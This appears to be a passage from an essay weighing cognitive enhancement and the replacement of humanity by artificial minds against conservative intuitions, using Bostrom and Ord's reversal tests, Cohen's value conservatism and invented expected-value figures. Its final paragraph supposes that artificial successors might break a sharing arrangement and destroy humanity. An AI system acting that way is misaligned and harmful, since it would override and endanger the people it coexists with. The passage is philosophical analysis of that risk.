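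Enhancement would let humans have the understanding themselves, but it would be slow. A child whose parents choose her embryo today will not finish a doctorate until the 2050s, and her expected advantage is only 5 to 7 IQ points. An effective drug would be much faster, but nobody has one. Radical enhancement might let people answer questions that nobody alive today can, but unenhanced people would be no better able to follow the answers than if a machine had found them.

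AI systems already produce results much faster than people do, and they might also help people understand those results. A student can ask an AI system to explain a step ten times without embarrassment. It is uncertain whether the explanations will be good enough, but OpenAI has promised to write clearer papers and to fund workshops on the results it has published. The independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI called publication the start of a process, because people need time to understand the work and fit it into what they already know (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026)). Kontorovich calls the results a gift to mathematics (Marketplace's *What it means when AI helps solve complex math problems* (2026)).

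Better institutions could make more use of the minds we have. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Differences in early test scores explained less than a third of this gap. They calculated that if women, ethnic minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families, America would have four times as many inventors.

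That is close to the nearly fourfold rise in the number of people above 145 if everyone gained 6.5 IQ points. We can't predict from either figure how many more discoveries people would make, and closing the gap between rich and poor children might be as hard as persuading every couple to use IVF. But anyone who supports enhancement because the world needs more scientists should be at least as interested in talented children who never get the chance to become scientists.

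Institutions can also waste understanding. The mathematician M. Levent Doğan, who replied to the medallists alongside Nguyen, agrees with them that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they publish. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it. AI has also given researchers a reason to be secretive. Some no longer end their papers with open questions, for fear that AI companies will collect them (The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026)). Willison (2026) quotes Terence Tao's warning that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first.

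Some mathematicians and computer scientists are trying to change these incentives. OpenAI's advisers want AI companies to disclose the prompts and computing power behind each result, and not to use breakthroughs as marketing (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). Three computer scientists coordinating the review of a later OpenAI proof have asked their field how to credit people who check and explain results found by machines, according to Inc. Russia. At present, a young mathematician who spent two years making a machine's 100-page proof understandable to students might have no new theorem to show for it, and could easily lose a job to someone who had published five.

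## How should these intuitions be weighed against the benefits?

A person can agree that greater understanding would be very valuable and still feel that it would be wrong to make people far more intelligent or to let machines replace us. The feeling might be a response to something important that nobody has yet explained, or it might just be a preference for what we are used to.

### The reversal test

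People often prefer an option just because they already have it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate for filling in a questionnaire. The researchers assigned the gifts at random, so about half the students should have received the one they liked less. When offered a swap, about 90 percent kept what they had. Electricity customers in California showed a similar preference. Among those with a very reliable supply, 60 percent chose to keep it, and 6 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among the customers who already had the less reliable service, 58 percent preferred it.

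A student may prefer to keep her mug just because she has grown fond of it, and that is not a mistake. Bostrom and Ord use "status quo bias" only for the mistake of judging one outcome better than another because it is the present one. To detect it, they propose the reversal test, which means asking someone who thinks raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would be bad too. If he says yes, as almost everyone would, he has to believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That could be true, but it would be quite a coincidence, so he needs to explain why. If he can't, he probably prefers the present level just because he is used to it.

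The rise in test scores over the twentieth century makes it harder to believe that today's level of intelligence happens to be the best one. Someone who opposed enhancement in 1950 would have been defending a lower level than opponents defend today.

An objection can pass the test. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, because buildings and clothes suit people of our present height. They also think Michael Sandel may pass, since he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they do now. The President's Council on Bioethics did less well. It expressed doubts about much longer lives, said it would not want shorter ones either, and denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but did not discuss the question further.

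The test applies only to objections about consequences. A Catholic who objects to discarding embryos isn't claiming that today's average intelligence is ideal, so the test doesn't address her objection.

### Reasons to stay where we are

Evolution might explain why our present level of intelligence is best. A human heart is about the right size for a human body, because people whose hearts were much too large or too small left fewer descendants. Bostrom and Ord reply that intelligence is different. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but these drawbacks mattered far more before supermarkets and caesarean sections. Some abilities that are useful now, such as algebra, were also of no use to our ancestors, and the traits that evolution favours need not be good for us.

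A second explanation is that change is disruptive. The United States might be better off with the metric system but still be right not to switch. Enhancement would also be disruptive, since schools would have to rewrite their courses and some parents would struggle to keep up with their children. Bostrom and Ord point out that society would go through this disruption once and enjoy the benefits permanently. They add that clever children already grow up with less clever parents, and nobody concludes that it would be better if those children were less clever.

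The argument from risk is stronger. Even if greater intelligence would probably be better, we might reasonably keep our current level if the possible losses were much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that unforeseen effects can also be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen medicine, music or jokes. This is a good point, but the example is not entirely reassuring, because *Australopithecus* is extinct.

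Someone who fears catastrophe can also give the kind of explanation the test requires. He might say that less intelligent people would be poorer and sicker, while more intelligent people would be more likely to invent something that kills everyone. Whether he is right depends on uncertain evidence about attackers and defenders, but it would be unfair to accuse him of mere status quo bias.

### The poisoned water supply

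Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to deal with several of these replies at once. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply, nobody can remove it, and it will cause everyone mild brain damage. But scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Nearly everyone would say people should take it.

Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they ever were as their brains recover. It seems absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it is hard to see why it would be bad to use the therapy in a world where nobody had poisoned the water, since the result is the same.

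This is the double reversal test. It works because "keeping things as they are" first means keeping the same level of intelligence, and later means leaving things alone. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to bring the poison back has already taken the costs and risks of higher intelligence into account.

Some of the absurdity comes from the poison, though. If the therapy were a daily pill instead, people who wanted their old level of intelligence could stop taking it when the chemical disappeared, which would not be absurd. Bostrom and Ord similarly say that if people took growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, they might have reason to stop once the danger had passed. Most people would probably keep taking the intelligence pill, but they would do so because they liked its effects.

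The story also supports only a small gain in intelligence, equal to what mild brain damage takes away. Bostrom and Ord suggest repeating the poisoning until average ability is far above today's. They ask at which step people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. A critic may be unable to name the step and still deny that the final result would be good, just as someone can see that a man is bald without knowing which lost hair made him so.

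### When it is rational to prefer what exists

*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) argues that preferring the existing state is sometimes fully rational. It opens with Coca-Cola's decision in 1985 to replace its original recipe with a sweeter one that had done better in blind tastings. Customers were furious, and the company brought the old drink back. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Even if the new children were better in every way, Job would have reason to wish he had kept the first ones.

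Nebel relies on Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things. A person who shares this bias can answer the reversal test by saying that raising and lowering human intelligence would both damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present ways of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence may still outweigh this reason for preserving what exists.

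He also describes a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right, with no accidents, confusion or expense. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because Britain drives on the left now. Someone who appeals to Cohen therefore has to show that what enhancement would change is more like Job's children than like the side of the road. An average IQ looks much more like the side of the road. Friendship and the bond between parents and children look more like Job's children, but it is far from clear that a few extra IQ points would harm either.

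Philosophers disagree about where this reason to preserve things comes from. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we become attached to things that are part of our lives, and that it hurts to lose them. If that were the whole explanation, the reason to preserve humanity would weaken as people became less attached to it, and would vanish once nobody was left to feel the loss. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that people who care only about outcomes can explain many of Cohen's examples by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. On that account, an old thing is worth more than it first appeared, and the reason to keep it would not depend on anyone's feelings.

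### Repugnance, and where intuitions come from

Conservatives have another reason to trust feelings they can't defend. Traditions may contain the wisdom of many generations, including lessons whose reasons people have forgotten, and a sense that enhancement is wrong might reflect one of them. In *Enhancing Conservatism*, Roache and Savulescu (2016) trace this attitude to Edmund Burke, who praised the English for reforming their government by precedent rather than inventing a new one. They agree that radical revolutions have often gone badly. But they point out that valuing intelligence is also part of our traditions, so it isn't obvious whether tradition counts for or against enhancing it.

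They also give two reasons not to settle the matter by intuition. First, people's intuitions differ, so we need something else to decide between them. Second, intuitions change. Raymond Vande Wiele objected to IVF so strongly that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it, but about ten years later he became co-director of an IVF clinic. Leon Kass himself complained that people had been "softened up" to the idea of cloning since the 1960s.

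Kass could correctly reply that people also get used to bad things, and Roache and Savulescu accept that people would probably come to tolerate enhancement even if it were wrong. But unfamiliarity can also make people uncomfortable with something harmless, so their comfort or discomfort alone doesn't show whether enhancement is wrong.

Repugnance can still be useful evidence, depending on how selective it is. As an invented example, suppose people feel revulsion at 80 percent of the new technologies that really are wrong and at 40 percent of the harmless ones. Someone who thought a technology equally likely to be wrong or harmless should then raise their estimate that it is wrong to 67 percent after learning that people found it revolting. If people felt revulsion at 70 percent of harmless technologies, the estimate would rise only to 53 percent. Americans' change of opinion about IVF suggests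 that revulsion at new ways of having children is not very selective.

Roache and Savulescu propose a way to find out what people who feel this repugnance are objecting to. They imagine a treatment that increases wisdom, humility and gratitude for one's children, the qualities Kass and Sandel fear we would lose. Someone who still found the treatment repugnant could not be objecting to the loss of those qualities. She might be objecting to the use of technology on the mind, but then she should ask why she doesn't object to coffee, which also affects the mind.

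Other critics argue that evolution would have made humans care about the survival of their own kind whether or not humanity was worth preserving, so our caring is little evidence of its worth. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who treats the feeling as a way of perceiving that worth. But evolution also made us dislike pain and love our children, and few people conclude that pain is harmless or that their children don't matter. The objection also doesn't work against Quigley's view, because if losing humanity would hurt people who are attached to it, that hurt is a harm wherever the attachment came from.

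### Putting a premium on what we have

A large enough gain can outweigh Cohen's bias, so the bias works like a premium on the existing thing. Suppose that thing is worth 100 and the premium is 30. A conservative will replace it only with something worth more than 130, so she will refuse a replacement worth 120 and accept one worth 140.

Nobody can measure *k*, but a person can roughly estimate her own by asking how much better the successors would have to be before she accepted humanity's replacement. She would be double-counting if she included something, such as humanity's long history, in both the 100 and the premium.

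The premium assumes that we know what the replacement is worth, which we wouldn't. Suppose that humanity is worth 100, and that artificial successors would be worth 300 with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise nothing, perhaps because they turned out to feel nothing. All of these figures are inventions. Without a premium, replacing humanity now is worth

0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 0 = 120

That is more than 100, so someone who had to choose today and cared only about expected value would replace humanity. But suppose people could wait, at a cost of 5, until they learned the truth about the successors. They would then replace humanity only if the successors were worth 300. Waiting is worth

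0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 175

Waiting is much better because replacement is permanent. Waiting preserves humanity in the 60 percent of cases where replacing it would have been a disaster.

A premium of 30 lowers the value of replacing humanity now from 120 to 90, which is worse than keeping it. It lowers the value of waiting only to 163, because people who wait often end up keeping humanity. A modest premium is therefore enough to rule out replacement today, but ruling out replacement by successors that people knew to be worth 300 would take a premium of at least 200.

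Waiting is not always the best choice. If the other figures stay the same and there is no premium, it stops being worthwhile in these circumstances:

| What changes | Waiting is no longer best if |
|---|---|
| The cost of waiting | it is more than 60 |
| The chance that the successors are worth 300 | it is above 95% or below 2.5% |
| How often what people learn is correct | it is less than about 61% of the time |
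| The risk of a catastrophe during the wait, which replacing humanity now would avoid | it is more than about 31% |

The most doubtful assumption is that people will learn whether artificial minds are conscious. If they never do, waiting only loses value. The choice is then between a certain 100 and a gamble worth 120, and anyone with a premium above 20 should refuse the gamble. The example also assumes that the successors can't have negative value, though they might suffer. And it measures everything on one scale, which leaves out whether anyone has the right to make this decision for everybody else.

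### Three cases

The objections bear very differently on embryo screening, on radical enhancement that people choose for themselves, and on the replacement of humanity:

| Objection | Embryo screening for a few IQ points | Voluntary radical enhancement | Full replacement by artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present level of intelligence is best | Very weak | Weak | Irrelevant |
| We should keep what we value | Very weak | Moderate | Strong |
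| People find it repugnant | Weak | Weak to moderate | Moderate |
| We could not undo a mistake | Weak | Moderate to strong | Very strong |
| It would harm other people | Moderate | Strong | Very strong, unless everyone agreed |

A gain of five or six IQ points from embryo screening would be about as large as the gain many countries saw over two decades of the twentieth century. It is hard to name anything valuable that those countries lost because people got better at tests, so the premium should be close to zero. A mistake would also be fairly easy to correct, because the next generation of parents could stop screening.

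The remaining objections concern harm to other people, such as the pressure on parents and the advantage for those who can pay. Bostrom and Ord apply their test to inequality by asking whether the world would improve if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. Hardly anyone thinks it would. But someone who worries about inequality doesn't have to think the present gap is ideal. She may want to narrow it by helping the poor, and can oppose brain damage because it is a terrible thing to do to anyone.

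**Voluntary radical enhancement.** The reversal test is much less help here, as Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote. The best level of intelligence is unlikely to be within five points of ours, but it could plausibly lie between our level and that of a being who thinks a million times faster. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors recognise. Someone can consistently want people to be somewhat cleverer but not vastly cleverer.

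It is also hard to know whose values should decide. Blackford (2021) argues in *Destiny and Desire* that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judged it. He thinks we probably have to choose by the values we have now. In everyday life this isn't a serious problem, because our values include some willingness to change. Someone who becomes a parent expects to care about different things afterwards, and is usually content with that. But nobody has experienced a change as large as radical enhancement, so Blackford concludes there is some reason to proceed in small steps.

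If only some people enhance themselves, humanity continues, so the premium applies mainly to what they and those close to them would lose. The premium would be larger if everyone changed together. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* discusses Robert Sparrow's suggestion that, since women live longer than men, parents who want the best for their children should all have girls. Each girl might have an excellent life, but a world without men would be a drastic break with human life as we know it, and a conservative has a reason to refuse it. The strongest objections to radical enhancement are still the dangers to unenhanced people, who might come under the power of people they could no longer understand.

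The reversal test doesn't apply to full replacement, because opponents of replacement need not think that greater intelligence is bad. They may hope that humans become far cleverer. A more revealing test is to suppose that artificial minds had always lived on Earth, and ask whether they should agree to be replaced by humans. Someone who thinks human lives are better should say yes, while a follower of Cohen should say no and can consistently oppose replacement in our own world too.

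The whole premium counts against replacing humanity, as do the risk that the successors feel nothing and the wishes of billions of people who never agreed. The benefits are also smaller than they look. If artificial minds can make discoveries and explain them to us, we don't have to disappear to get the discoveries. Replacement adds only the value of the successors' own lives, and perhaps the resources that humans would otherwise use, so Shiller's argument has to rest on how good those lives would be.

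### Would better policies answer the objections?

Cautious supporters of enhancement often recommend making changes slowly. This helps if someone is watching the results and can stop. Otherwise, going slowly may only make a large loss easier to overlook. Suppose a change would raise the value of the world from 100 to 140 but destroy so much of what we cherish that the premium is 50. A conservative should refuse, since the gain of 40 is less than the premium. Now suppose the change is divided into ten steps, each adding 4 and destroying a tenth of what we cherish. If she counts a premium of 5 at each step, she will refuse every one. If each loss seems too small to count, she will accept all ten, and with them the full change she should have refused. However, people may form new attachments along the way, and those count too.

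A conservative may also have reason to accept some enhancements. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, starts from Cohen's view and argues that enhancement may be essential to maintain our present system of values. This is plausible where machines are changing the world anyway. Someone who values the role of human judgement in science might want cleverer humans so that it can keep that role. But the argument supports only enhancements that would protect what we value, and five extra IQ points would hardly let anyone keep up with a machine that writes hundreds of mathematical papers.

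Another common proposal is to leave the choice to individuals. This answers the complaint that enhancement is forced on people who don't want it, at least when adults choose for themselves. But an embryo can't choose, and individual choice does nothing to stop the arms race between families or to protect other people from what the enhanced might do.

Reversibility would help more. In the example above, if people could bring humanity back without loss whenever the successors turned out to be worthless, trying replacement at once would be worth 180, slightly more than waiting. But nobody could bring back the people who had died or the traditions that had ended with them. An implant with an off switch is more realistic, and it would make a trial of enhancement much safer. Even then, a person whose values had changed might not want to switch it off, though her former self would have disliked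 the result.

The last proposal is to keep an unenhanced humanity alongside whatever comes next. Blackford recounts that in 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal expected a conflict between people who wanted to remain human and people who wanted to remake themselves with machines, and thought humanity would resolve it by splitting in two. Such a split would preserve nearly all of the premium, because the humanity we value would still exist.

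Sharing the world might also produce the best result on the invented figures. Suppose that making room for the successors lowered humanity's value from 100 to 90, and that the two values can be added. Sharing now would be worth 90 + 0.4 × 300 = 210. Waiting to learn the successors' value, and sharing only if it was 300, would be worth 0.4 × 390 + 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 211, which is practically the same. But if there were a 20 percent chance that the successors would break the arrangement and destroy humanity, sharing now would be worth 192 and waiting first would be worth about 204. The greater that danger, the stronger the case for waiting, and humanity could do little to reduce the danger if it had fallen far behind the successors.
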